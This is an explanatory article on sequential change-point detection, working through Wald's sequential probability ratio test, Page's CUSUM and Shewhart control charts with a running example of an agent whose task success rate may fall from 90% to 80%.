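# Sequential change-point detection for monitoring deployed agents: Wald's sequential probability ratio test and Page's CUSUM

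## The monitoring problem: a stream of data, an unknown change and an alarm

Sequential change-point detection is the branch of statistics that deals with data arriving one observation at a time from a source whose behaviour may change at an unknown moment. It aims to raise an alarm soon after the change and seldom before it. Factories used it first, to check whether machines still made parts to specification. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, list power networks, internet traffic and video surveillance among the later uses. The same problem arises with a deployed agent, meaning a trained controller or a piece of software that keeps acting after its developers have finished testing it. The tests covered the agent and its surroundings as they were at the time, but a sensor can later drift, or users can start sending different requests.

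Suppose an agent completes 90% of the tasks it receives until, at a moment nobody observes, its success rate drops to 80%. Its operator has only a record of successes and failures, and must decide when that record justifies an alarm.

Counting recent failures doesn't reliably show whether the agent has degraded. Suppose it fails 4 of its last 20 tasks, which is the degraded agent's failure rate. A healthy agent fails 4 or more out of 20 about 13% of the time, so an operator who raised the alarm at 4 failures would raise several false alarms in every thousand tasks. Waiting for more data makes false alarms rarer, but a degraded agent may be handling every task in the meantime.

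### The vocabulary of monitoring

The *stream* is the sequence of numbers or vectors x₁, x₂, x₃, … that a monitor reads from the running agent. Here each x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, though rewards, sensor readings or scores would do as well. The *change point*, written ν, is the unknown time from which the stream follows a different distribution. In Wang and Xie's formulation, the observations before ν come from the *pre-change distribution* f₀, those from ν onwards come from the *post-change distribution* f₁, all of them are independent, and ν = ∞ if nothing ever changes. (Some authors, among them Johnson, Moriarty and Peskir, in *Detecting Changes in Real-Time Data*, let ν stand for the last observation before the change, so formulas from different sources can be off by one.)

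Operators usually know much more about f₀ than about f₁. They can estimate f₀ from *baseline data*, recordings of normal operation, but they have no comparable data for f₁ because the fault has not happened yet. Wang and Xie suggest choosing f₁ to represent either a particular anomaly the operator fears or the smallest change the operator wants to detect. The 80% in the example could be either.

The monitor declares a change at an *alarm time* τ, which it must choose using only the data seen so far. In most procedures, the monitor updates a statistic after each observation, and τ is the first time the statistic exceeds a threshold h. An alarm before the change point ν is a *false alarm*. For an alarm after ν, the *detection delay* is the number of observations between ν and the alarm. The usual measure of false alarms is the *average run length to false alarm*, ARL₀, which is the mean number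 of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. Raising h increases both ARL₀ and the detection delay.

An alarm is evidence of a change in the stream, which may not come from a change in the agent. If users begin to send harder tasks, the success rate falls even though the agent has not changed, and a monitor that uses only successes and failures cannot distinguish this from a decline in the agent itself.

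Work on learned controllers uses several terms from reinforcement learning. The *state* is a description of the agent's situation at one step, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The *reward* is a number that scores the outcome of each step. An *episode* is one complete run from a starting state to an end. A *Markov decision process* is a mathematical model in which the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. In the running example, an episode is a task and its total reward is 1 or 0. Rewards at neighbouring steps within an episode tend to depend on one another, so the assumption of independent observations is easier to defend for whole episodes than for single steps.

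### How much should one failure count?

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time. The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is its probability under the second hypothesis divided by its probability under the first, so heads has a ratio of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and tails has a ratio of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. For independent tosses the ratios multiply, so two heads and a tail give 1.2 × 1.2 × 0.8 ≈ 1.15, which slightly favours the second hypothesis.

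Logarithms turn the product into a sum, to which each head adds 0.182 and from which each tail subtracts 0.223. If the coin really is biased, the sum grows on average by

0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 ≈ 0.020 per toss.

This average is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of the biased distribution from the fair one. In general, the divergence is the mean of log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) when x comes from f₁. For a stream of independent observations, it is also the *information number* I, the average evidence from one observation after the change. Here it is only 0.020 per toss, so it takes many tosses to tell the two coins apart. In an example in the textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a scientist who accepts a 5% chance of error in either direction must plan on 280 tosses and call the coin biased if 154 or more are heads.

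For the agent, a success has the ratio 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89 and a failure has the ratio 0.2/0.1 = 2. In logarithms, a success subtracts 0.118 from the sum and a failure adds 0.693, so one failure offsets nearly six successes. Before the change, the sum falls by about 0.037 per task on average. After the change, it rises by an average of 0.8 × (−0.118) + 0.2 × 0.693 ≈ 0.044 per task, about twice the coin's rate. Evidence of 20 to 1 corresponds to a sum of about 3.0, and a sum that starts at zero when the agent degrades takes about 67 tasks to reach that level.

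### Why repeating a 5% test fails

Repeating an ordinary significance test, the obvious way to monitor an agent, makes a false alarm more likely with each test. The usual 5% false-positive rate applies to a single test on a sample whose size the analyst fixed in advance. Suppose the operator tests each new batch of 20 tasks and raises an alarm at five or more failures. A healthy agent produces such a batch with probability 4.3%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.957¹⁰ ≈ 36% after ten batches and about 99% after a hundred. A healthy agent that handles 100 tasks a day would set off a false alarm every four or five days on average.

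Testing all the data gathered so far, instead of fresh batches, slows this growth because each test shares most of its data with the one before, but the chance of a false positive still rises with more looks. In figures published in 1969 and reproduced in the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*, Armitage and colleagues put that chance at 14.2% after 5 equally spaced looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, got nearly the same numbers when they simulated 20,000 trials of a reading app that had no effect. They tested the scores after every ten pupils per group and stopped at the first result significant at the 5% level. By the tenth look 19.5% of the trials had produced a false positive, and by the hundredth 37.6%, compared with 5.1% for a single test at the end. If the looks continue forever, the chance goes to 1, because a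 running sum of random deviations eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of its standard error.

Designers of clinical trials deal with this by making each test stricter. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson calculated in 1974 that ten tests at a level of 1.07% each keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. This method requires knowing the number of tests in advance, but a deployed agent may run for years.

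Likelihood ratios allow repeated testing as data arrive. In the coin example, a scientist who has used the 5% test after 280 tosses without a verdict may not toss 50 more times and test again, because the first test has already used up the permitted 5% chance of a false rejection. With a running product of likelihood ratios, the scientist could instead keep multiplying in new tosses and reject fairness once the product exceeds 20. The chance of a false rejection would stay at or below 5% however long the tossing went on. Patra and Jha tried a procedure of this type, an *e-process*, and it gave false positives in only 2.2% of their trials. However, it was slower to detect real effects. When the app had an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the e-process had found it in 21% of trials by 200 pupils per group, compared with 52% for a single test planned at that size.

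Even so, a cap on the lifetime chance of a false alarm is an awkward target for a monitor that runs indefinitely. To keep the total chance under 5% forever, the monitor has to make false alarms less and less likely as time passes, so a change in the third year will generally take longer to detect than the same change in the first week. Much of change-point detection therefore accepts that false alarms will happen and uses ARL₀ to control how often they do.

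### Judging each observation alone

Walter Shewhart's *control chart*, the oldest tool in the field, tests each observation separately, without using earlier ones. Its centre line is the process's mean before any change, and it raises an alarm when a point falls more than three standard deviations to either side. If each point has probability p of falling outside these limits, the average wait for an alarm is 1/p observations. For normally distributed data, p is 0.27% when nothing has changed, so the average wait for a false alarm, ARL₀, is about 370 observations. After the mean shifts by one standard deviation, p is still only 2.3%, and the average delay is 44 observations.

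The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* sets these waits beside those of one version of Page's cumulative sum procedure, CUSUM, which adds up evidence across observations:

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Shewhart chart: average observations to an alarm | CUSUM: average observations to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change, so ARL₀) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
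| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects small shifts about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, with fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is faster only when the shift is so large that a single observation reveals it, so factories often run both.

The agent's drop from 90% to 80% success is a small shift. A single task's result cannot exceed any sensible limit, so the operator would have to chart batches. With 20 tasks to a batch, the three-standard-deviation limit lies just above six failures, so the alarm goes off at seven. A healthy agent reaches seven about once in 420 batches, or 8,400 tasks, so false alarms are acceptably rare. The degraded agent reaches it in only 8.7% of batches, so the average delay is around 230 tasks. Much of this delay is avoidable, because the chart treats a batch with six failures as normal even though such a batch is 12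 times as probable from the degraded agent as from the healthy one. Two such batches in a row are about 150 times as probable from the degraded agent, but they don't trigger the alarm either.

### From Shewhart to Page

Shewhart proposed the control chart in an internal Bell Laboratories memo in 1924 and began publishing on the subject the next year. The next large step came out of war production, when the mathematician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group. The group's members also included Milton Friedman, Harold Hotelling and Leonard Savage (Conversable Economist, *Lessons from World War II Statisticians*, 2020). The SPRT evaluates the evidence after every observation and stops as soon as it is sufficient, so it needs substantially fewer observations than a fixed-size test. The National Defense Research Committee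 thought this saving valuable enough to keep from the enemy and had Wald describe the test in a restricted report dated September 1943. The public version, Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, appeared in June 1945. In 1954, E. S. Page published the CUSUM procedure in a paper on the continuous inspection of factory output. Proofs of its optimality followed from Lorden in 1971 and Moustakides in 1986.

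### Two hypotheses, or a switch between them

Wald's test and Page's CUSUM add up the same log-likelihood ratios, which is perhaps why people confuse the problems they solve. Wald's test ends by choosing between two hypotheses, one of which has held since the first observation. It suits an acceptance test, where the operator wants to find out in as few trial tasks as possible whether a new version of the agent is a 90% agent or an 80% agent.

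Page's procedure is for an agent that was sound when monitoring began but may become unsound at an unknown time ν. The monitor can never stop and declare "no change", because the change may still come later, so it either raises an alarm or continues. Johnson and colleagues point out that Wald's problem has two hypotheses, while change detection has in effect one for each possible change point.

Confusing Wald's test with Page's CUSUM can delay detection or lead an operator to misread an alarm. Suppose an operator sums log-likelihood ratios from the day of deployment and waits for the total to become large. Over 1,000 healthy tasks the sum falls by an average of 0.037 per task, to about −37. After the change it rises by an average of 0.044 per task, so it takes about 830 degraded tasks just to return to zero. Page's procedure avoids this delay by resetting the sum to zero whenever it would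 fall below zero. Wald's test itself would almost certainly have accepted the 90% hypothesis and stopped long before the change, leaving the agent unmonitored. It is also a mistake to treat a CUSUM alarm as a test result with a 5% error rate. If left running, the CUSUM eventually raises an alarm even on a healthy agent, and ARL₀ is only the average time this takes.

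## Wald's sequential probability ratio test

According to *Testing randomness* (2019), Wald designed his test in April 1943 to decide between two *simple* hypotheses from independent observations. A hypothesis is simple if it fixes the probability of every possible observation. "The agent succeeds on 90% of tasks" is simple, but "the agent succeeds on at least 85% of tasks" is not, because it covers a range of distributions. Under H₀, every observation comes from f₀, the distribution of normal operation, and under H₁, every observation comes from f₁.

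The operator picks a lower boundary a, below zero, and an upper boundary b, above zero. A running sum starts at S₀ = 0, and the nth observation adds its log-likelihood ratio:

Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ + Zₙ, where Zₙ = log(f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ)).

After each observation the operator does one of three things:

- If Sₙ ≥ b, stop and accept H₁.
- If Sₙ ≤ a, stop and accept H₀.
- Otherwise, take another observation.

A fixed-size test compares the same sum with a single cut-off after a number of observations the operator chose in advance. In Wald's test, the number of observations, N, depends on the data.

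The operator can make two errors. The first is accepting H₁ when H₀ is true, which has probability α and in an acceptance test means rejecting a sound agent. The second is accepting H₀ when H₁ is true, which has probability β and means approving a bad agent.

### Where the boundaries come from

Take any sequence of observations that ends with the operator accepting H₁. Its likelihood ratio is e^(S_N), which is at least e^b, so the sequence is at least e^b times as probable under H₁ as under H₀. Adding up all such sequences gives the probability of accepting H₁, which is 1 − β under H₁ and α under H₀. Therefore

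1 − β ≥ e^b × α.

The same reasoning for sequences that end at the lower boundary gives

β ≤ e^a × (1 − α).

Mathematicians call this step a *change of measure*, because it obtains a probability under one distribution by reweighting probabilities under another. If the sum always lands exactly on a boundary when the test stops, both inequalities become equalities, and solving them gives Wald's boundaries:

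b = log((1 − β)/α) and a = log(β/(1 − α)).

With α = β = 0.05 these are ±log 19, or ±2.94. The boundaries depend only on the error rates, though the distributions f₀ and f₁ affect how quickly the sum reaches a boundary. The same numbers therefore appear in unrelated fields. *Severe head injury in children*, a study of intensive care in England and Wales, used limits of ±2.9 for 5% errors and ±4.6 for 1% errors in charts that tested whether the odds of death had doubled.

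### Overshoot

In most applications the sum jumps past the boundary instead of landing on it. This excess, called the *overshoot*, makes Wald's boundaries approximate. Lauritzen (2004), in *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, tells students that the approximation is very good. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, are less satisfied with it because the boundaries guarantee only that the two actual error rates add up to at most α + β, so one of them can exceed its target.

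How much this matters depends on the size of the steps. In the running example, a failure doubles the likelihood ratio, so a test that ends at the upper boundary finishes with a ratio between 19 and 38. A success multiplies the ratio by 8/9, so a test that ends at the lower boundary finishes with a ratio between 1/19 and 1/21.4. With these limits, the two inequalities show that the true α is between 2.5% and just over 5%, and the true β is between 4.4% and 5.1%. The test is almost as safe as intended, but it may be stricter about α than necessary and so need more observations. The approximation would be worse if a sound agent failed 1% of tasks and a bad one 10%, because a single failure would then multiply the ratio by ten.

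An operator who needs a guarantee can use b = log(1/α) and a = log β, which keep both error rates at or below their targets regardless of overshoot. For 5% error rates, this moves the boundaries from ±2.94 to ±3.00 and adds one or two tasks on average.

Fischer and Ramdas avoid some of the waste by capping the likelihood ratio at the boundary, since evidence beyond it doesn't affect the decision. They then raise the ratio after other outcomes to keep its expected value under H₀ unchanged. Suppose H₀ is a 90% success rate, the ratio against it is 15, and the boundary is 20. Without the cap, a failure would raise the ratio to 30 and a success would lower it to 13.3. With the cap, a failure raises it to 20 and a success lowers it only to 14.4, since 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 14.4 ≈ 15. The modified test never stops later than the test with the conservative boundaries, and in their simulations it also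 needed fewer observations than the test with Wald's approximate boundaries.

### Wald's identity and the expected number of observations

To find out how long the test takes, Wald used an identity for sums with a random number of terms. If Z₁, Z₂, … are independent with the same distribution and a finite mean, and E(N) is finite, then

E(S_N) = E(N) × E(Z).

The identity holds even though N depends on the data, because the decision to take observation j depends only on the first j − 1 observations. Zⱼ is therefore independent of the event N ≥ j and contributes E(Z) × P(N ≥ j) to the expected sum. Adding these contributions over all j gives E(Z) × E(N), because the probabilities P(N ≥ j) add up to E(N).

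The identity also needs E(N) to be finite. The MIT course notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) prove this by dividing the run into blocks. In the running example, 50 successes in a row would move the sum past the lower boundary from anywhere inside the interval. An agent with a 90% success rate has a 0.5% chance of producing 50 straight successes, so each block of 50 tasks has at least that chance of ending the test. The probability that the test is still running therefore falls exponentially with the number of blocks, which makes E(N) finite.

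Ignoring overshoot, S_N equals either a or b, with probabilities that follow from α and β. Dividing its expected value by the mean step gives

E₀(N) ≈ [αb + (1 − α)a] / E₀(Z) and E₁(N) ≈ [(1 − β)b + βa] / I,

where the subscripts show which hypothesis is true. The divisor I is the information number, the mean step under H₁. Under H₀ the mean step is negative, and so is the numerator.

### A 90% agent or an 80% agent?

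Suppose an operator wants to know whether a new version of the agent succeeds on 90% of tasks (H₀) or 80% (H₁), with a 5% risk of error either way. As before, a failure adds 0.693 to the sum and a success subtracts 0.118. The test accepts H₁ if the sum reaches 2.94 and H₀ if it reaches −2.94. It can accept H₁ after five tasks if all of them fail, since 5 × 0.693 = 3.47. Accepting H₀ takes at least 25 tasks, because 25 successes in a row bring the sum just past −2.94.

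Because every failure adds the same amount and every success subtracts the same amount, the operator can run the test by counting failures. After n tasks, the sum has reached the upper boundary if there have been at least 0.145n + 3.63 failures, and the lower boundary if there have been at most 0.145n − 3.63.

| Tasks completed | Accept 90% if failures are at most | Accept 80% if failures are at least |
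|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 8 |
| 50 | 3 | 11 |
| 100 | 10 | 19 |
| 150 | 18 | 26 |
| 200 | 25 | 33 |

The table shows only a few checkpoints, whereas the test applies the rule after every task.

The mean step is 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.118 ≈ −0.0367 under H₀ and, as before, 0.0444 under H₁.

Under H₀ the sum ends at −2.94 with probability 0.95 and at 2.94 with probability 0.05, so its expected final value is −0.9 × 2.94 = −2.65. Under H₁ it is +2.65. By Wald's identity,

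E₀(N) ≈ 2.65/0.0367 ≈ 72 tasks

E₁(N) ≈ 2.65/0.0444 ≈ 60 tasks.

For a fixed-size test, the usual normal approximation requires

n ≈ [1.645 × (√(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² = [1.645 × 0.7/0.1]² ≈ 133 tasks,

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. The SPRT therefore saves about 46% of the tasks on average if the agent is sound and 55% if it isn't.

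These savings are typical. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, studied the limiting case in which the sum moves continuously, as a Brownian motion, and never overshoots. With equal error rates, the saving was 51% at errors of 5%, 58% at 1% and 64% at 0.1%. It always lies between 36% and 75%, but it approaches the upper limit very slowly, and a saving of 70% requires an error rate of about two in ten million. With unequal error rates, the saving can be much smaller. Doerks and colleagues found that, under whichever hypothesis takes longer to test, it almost vanishes for some very small and very unequal error rates.

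### The Wald-Wolfowitz theorem

Could some cleverer stopping rule do better than 72 and 60 tasks? A bound due to Wald answers most of this question. Take any sequential test with error rates α and β, suppose H₁ is true, and consider only the runs that end with the operator accepting H₁. The change of measure shows that e^(−S_N) averages α/(1 − β) over these runs. The mean of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the mean, so S_N must average at least log((1 − β)/α) over them. Over the runs that end in accepting H₀, it must average at least log(β/(1 − α)). Whatever the stopping rule, then, the expected final sum is at least

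(1 − β) log((1 − β)/α) + β log(β/(1 − α)),

which is 2.65 in the example. At 0.0444 per task, no test can collect that much evidence in fewer than 60 tasks on average.

An SPRT with no overshoot meets this bound exactly; otherwise it falls slightly short, by an amount that *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) identifies with the spread of the overshoot. Wald's efficiency argument ignored overshoot, but Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that the SPRT is optimal even when it overshoots. In the notation used here, their theorem is as follows.

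Let S be any SPRT of H₀ against H₁, with a < 0 < b, and let T be any other sequential test of the same two hypotheses with finite expected sample sizes. If T's probability of accepting H₁ under H₀ is no larger than S's, and its probability of accepting H₀ under H₁ is also no larger than S's, then

E₀(N_S) ≤ E₀(N_T) and E₁(N_S) ≤ E₁(N_T).

*The sequential probability ratio test* calls this result "unexpectedly strong". No test with the same error rates as S can use fewer observations on average when the agent is bad, even if it uses more when the agent is sound. The theorem compares S with tests that match its actual error rates, so an SPRT with Wald's approximate boundaries is also optimal, though its error rates differ a little from the ones the operator asked for.

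The proof treats the choice of test as a problem of minimising expected loss. Suppose H₀ has prior probability π, each observation adds the same fixed loss, and each wrong decision adds a penalty. After n observations, the best next decision depends on the data only through the likelihood ratio. Since the loss per observation is constant, the best rule doesn't depend on n either, and it is to continue while the ratio lies in a fixed interval and stop when it leaves. This rule is an SPRT. Conversely, for any SPRT and any π, some choice of observation loss and penalties makes that SPRT the rule with the smallest expected loss. A rival test with error rates no larger therefore cannot have a smaller average sample size, where the average gives weight π to H₀ and 1 − π to H₁. Since this holds for every π, however close to 0 or 1, the rival cannot have a smaller expected sample size under either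 hypothesis.

In *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio*, Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma (2025) give an elementary proof that the SPRT is optimal in one special case, a coin that lands heads with probability either ½ + ε or ½ − ε. With symmetric boundaries, the SPRT then means tossing until heads or tails leads by a fixed number. For a 60% or 40% coin, a lead of eight gives an error rate of 3.8% and takes 37 tosses on average. They represent any rival rule on a grid, with the number of heads on one axis and the number of tails on the other, and mark the squares where the rule stops. They then change a few squares at a time until the stopping squares form two parallel lines, which correspond to a fixed lead. Apart from an arbitrarily small increase at the start, these changes never raise a weighted total of errors and tosses, so the rival rule can't have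 been better than the fixed lead.

### Agents that are neither 90% nor 80%

The theorem covers only the two distributions named in the hypotheses, but a new agent's success rate could fall between those two, for example at 85.5%. At that rate the mean step is zero, so the sum reaches a boundary only through random variation. Wald's identity then reduces to 0 = 0 and can't give the expected number of tasks, but a companion identity for steps with mean zero, E(S_N²) = E(N) × Var(Z), gives about 106. The test takes longest near the rate at which the operator would care least about the verdict, a drawback Anderson complained about in *A Modification of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test to Reduce the Sample* (1960).

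With stricter error rates it can take longer than the fixed-size test, as the same formulas show:

| Error rate (each way) | SPRT, 90% agent | SPRT, 80% agent | SPRT, 85.5% agent | Fixed-size test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72 | 60 | 106 | 133 |
| 1% | 123 | 101 | 259 | 265 |
| 0.1% | 188 | 155 | 584 | 468 |

Anderson replaced the two constant boundaries with ones that change linearly with the number of observations, and capped the length of the test. For normally distributed data, this considerably reduced the average sample size when the true value lies between the two hypotheses. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* describes another remedy, due to Lorden, which runs two one-sided tests side by side. For the agent, one would compare 85.5% against 90% and the other 85.5% against 80%. The operator accepts 80% if 90% is ruled out first, and accepts 90% if 80%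 is ruled out first. With a suitable middle value, this rule comes close to minimising the worst expected sample size when the error rates are small.

The theorem also concerns average test length, so it doesn't limit the length of any single test. A diffusion approximation suggests that roughly one in eight tests of a 90% agent will still be running after 133 tasks, when the fixed-size test would have finished. An operator who can run only a limited number of trial tasks has to truncate the test and decide on the evidence so far, which changes the error rates. *Monitoring binary outcomes using risk-adjusted charts* (Gombay, Hussein and Steiner, 2011) reports that statisticians began producing truncated versions soon after Wald published the original.

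Dependence between observations is a more serious problem. The change-of-measure inequalities do not require independence, so they still hold if the operator can calculate the correct joint likelihood ratio. However, Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that the formulas for the expected sample size fail, and *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) adds that a test with two thresholds is no longer optimal in general.

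More often the operator assumes independence, which also makes the error rates wrong. Suppose tasks arrive in identical pairs, so that the agent always passes both or fails both. The second result adds no information, but the operator still counts it, which doubles the sum. When the sum reaches 2.94, the real evidence is only 1.47, or about 4.4 to 1. Ignoring overshoot, each error rate is then about 19% instead of 5%. Retries of a failed task, or a run of similar requests from one user, would cause a milder version of the same problem.

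### Why the SPRT is a poor monitor by itself

The SPRT stops once it accepts H₀. A sound agent that handles 100 tasks a day would usually pass within the first day, so a fault on the second day would go unnoticed.

The test also becomes less reliable if the agent changes partway through, because the earlier results are evidence only about the agent before the change. Fifty tasks from a sound agent lower the sum by 1.83 on average. If the sum stands at −1.83 when the success rate drops to 80%, the agent still has about a one in three chance of passing, meaning that the sum reaches the lower boundary before the upper one, compared with one in twenty for an agent that was bad from the start.

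Removing the lower boundary keeps the test running. With b = log(1/α) = 3.0, Ville's inequality, a result about running measures of evidence, still limits the lifetime chance of a false alarm to 5%. But the sum then sinks for as long as the agent works well, with the delay already described. If the agent degrades after n sound tasks, the average detection delay is about

(0.0367n + 3.0)/0.0444 ≈ 0.83n + 67 tasks.

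After a month at 100 tasks a day, n is 3,000 and the delay is about 2,550 tasks, or more than 25 days.

Hospitals that chart patient deaths have the same difficulty, since a unit's years of good results could hide a recent decline. *Severe head injury in children* calls this "accumulated credit", and its charts avoid it by resetting to zero in the same way as Page's CUSUM.

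## Page's CUSUM: the recursion and its run lengths

Page's procedure keeps a single number, W, which starts at W₀ = 0 and changes with each observation:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Zₙ).

Here Zₙ is the same log-likelihood ratio as in Wald's test. The monitor raises an alarm the first time Wₙ exceeds the threshold h.

For the agent whose success rate may fall from 90% to 80%, a failure adds 0.693 to W. A success subtracts 0.118, or less if W is already close to zero. Twelve tasks might go like this, with Sₙ as the plain sum without resets:

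| Task | Result | Step Zₙ | Plain sum Sₙ | Lowest Sₙ so far | Wₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | −0.118 | −0.118 | −0.118 | 0 |
| 2 | failure | +0.693 | 0.575 | −0.118 | 0.693 |
| 3 | success | −0.118 | 0.458 | −0.118 | 0.575 |
| 4 | success | −0.118 | 0.340 | −0.118 | 0.458 |
| 5 | success | −0.118 | 0.222 | −0.118 | 0.340 |
| 6 | success | −0.118 | 0.104 | −0.118 | 0.222 |
| 7 | success | −0.118 | −0.014 | −0.118 | 0.104 |
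| 8 | success | −0.118 | −0.131 | −0.131 | 0 |
| 9 | failure | +0.693 | 0.562 | −0.131 | 0.693 |
| 10 | failure | +0.693 | 1.255 | −0.131 | 1.386 |
| 11 | success | −0.118 | 1.137 | −0.131 | 1.269 |
| 12 | failure | +0.693 | 1.830 | −0.131 | 1.962 |

Six successes are enough to cancel the failure at task 2. The three failures near the end raise W to 1.96, a likelihood ratio of about 7 to 1, which is weak evidence for a monitor that runs all year. If the operator sets h = log 1000 ≈ 6.91, ten failures in a row trigger the alarm, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, but nine don't.

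Dividing every step and the threshold by 0.811 leaves the alarm times unchanged and makes W easier to interpret. A failure now adds 0.855, a success subtracts 0.145, and the threshold is 8.52, so W counts failures in excess of 14.5% of tasks. The alarm will also have gone off by the end of any stretch of 50 tasks with 16 failures, or of 100 tasks with 24. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the general version of this failure count, for batches of any size.

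### What the reset does

The plain sum S drifts down while the agent is healthy and up after it degrades. As the table shows, W is the height of S above its lowest point so far, so the alarm goes off when S has climbed h above that point, however low it is. Wang and Xie note that the average step is negative before the change and positive after it for any two distributions, as long as the operator has specified both correctly.

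This gives a quick estimate of the detection delay. If W is at zero when the agent degrades, W must rise by 6.91 at 0.0444 per task, which takes about 156 tasks. The delay is longest from zero, since a positive W has less far to rise.

The recursion can also be derived by searching for the change point. If the change happened at task j, the evidence for it is Zⱼ + … + Zₙ. The operator doesn't know j, so the natural statistic is the largest of these sums over all j, or zero if all are negative. A new observation adds the same Zₙ to every existing sum, so the largest stays largest and the monitor can discard the rest. Wang and Xie suggest that this explains much of CUSUM's popularity, since the memory and computation per observation stay constant however long the stream runs. Basseville and Nikiforov (1993), in *Detection of Abrupt Changes*, attribute to Lorden a related description in which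 a new test with no lower boundary starts at every observation, and the alarm goes off when any of them reaches h.

The j with the largest sum is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the change point, and it is the first observation after W was last zero. In the table, W was last zero after task 8, so if an alarm came at task 12, the estimated change point would be task 9.

This estimate can be quite inaccurate. A degraded agent still succeeds on 80% of its tasks, so W usually returns to zero several times before the final climb. If W is at zero when the agent degrades, the estimate is on average about 27 tasks too late. It can also be too early if a few chance failures raised W just before the change.

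### A test that restarts

Polunchenko (2016), in *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart*, credits Page with observing that CUSUM is Wald's test repeated, with boundaries at 0 and h. Each time the sum falls to zero or below, the test accepts normal operation and a new test begins with the next observation. CUSUM raises an alarm the first time a test ends at h.

Since the tests are independent, each has the same probability of ending at h, and the mean number of observations before an alarm is

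ARL = E(N) / P(a test ends at h),

where N is the length of one test. For the healthy agent, nine tests in ten end with their very first task, a success, and the average length is about three tasks. Only about one test in 12,400 ends at h. ARL₀ is therefore about 37,000 tasks, or roughly a year at 100 tasks a day. Basseville and Nikiforov give a general lower bound of e^h, which is 1,000 here, so in this example the bound is very cautious.

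After the fall to 80%, a test lasts 14.4 tasks on average and ends at h with probability 10.3%, which gives a mean delay of about 140 tasks. The quick estimate of 156 was somewhat high because it ignored resets, which cancel part of each downward step near zero and shorten the delay by about 21 tasks. It also ignored overshoot at the threshold, which adds about six.

Lowering h to 5.45 gives the CUSUM an ARL₀ of 8,400 tasks, the same as the Shewhart chart on batches of 20 tasks. The CUSUM's detection delay is then about 107 tasks, compared with 230 for the Shewhart chart.

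### Detecting a shift in a mean

Factory charts, and many charts of sensor readings, use a version for normally distributed data. Suppose normal operation has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ, and write z = (x − μ₀)/σ for an observation in standard units. If the mean rises by δ standard deviations, the log-likelihood ratio of one observation is

z²/2 − (z − δ)²/2 = δ(z − δ/2).

Dividing by the constant δ gives the usual form of the upper sum,

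Uₙ = max(0, Uₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k), with k = δ/2.

The *reference value* k lies halfway between the old mean and the new one, so an observation above k is more probable after the shift than before it. The usual choice k = 0.5 therefore tunes the chart to a shift of one standard deviation, and Moustakides's optimality result then applies to a shift of that size. Dividing by δ also rescales the threshold, so h in standard units corresponds to δh in log-likelihood units.

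A fall in the mean needs a sum of its own,

Lₙ = max(0, Lₙ₋₁ − zₙ − k),

and the two-sided chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds h. An operator who runs only the upper sum will find a fall harder to detect than no change at all. For an upper chart with an ARL₀ of 200, Bourazas puts the average wait for an alarm at about 970 observations if the mean has fallen by a quarter of a standard deviation.

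Operators rarely know δ, so they have to choose a value. They can use the smallest shift worth detecting, but Basseville and Nikiforov also suggest the most likely shift or the one that would do the most damage if missed.

Bourazas simulates a small shift. Ten samples of five observations each come from a standard normal distribution, and ten more from one whose mean is 0.2 higher, a shift of about 0.45 standard errors of the sample mean. No sample mean reaches the three-standard-deviation limit of a Shewhart chart, before or after the change. A CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 5.597 raises an alarm at sample 13, the third sample after the change. This was lucky, since the average delay for such a shift is about 22 samples. The CUSUM was last at zero at sample 7, so the estimated change point is sample 8, whereas the true one is sample 11.

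### Computing run lengths

Page also gave an integral equation for the mean run length from any starting level. The mean run length equals one, for the next observation, plus the average of the mean run lengths from the levels to which that observation could move the statistic. Polunchenko notes that the equation rarely has a closed-form solution. In practice, operators use an approximate formula, a discretised version of the problem, or simulation.

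David Siegmund's formula, from 1985, treats the sum as a continuous Brownian motion with a floor at zero. Let Δ be the average step, which is the true shift minus k, and let b be the height of the alarm boundary. Then

ARL ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), or b² if Δ = 0.

Siegmund sets b = h + 1.166, rather than b = h, to allow for overshoot at both the threshold and zero. With normally distributed steps, the sum passes the threshold by about 0.583 on average, and it would pass zero by about the same amount on the way down.

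Take the upper sum with k = 0.5 and h = 5. With no change, Δ = −0.5 and b = 6.166, so

ARL₀ ≈ (e^6.166 − 6.166 − 1)/0.5 ≈ 938.

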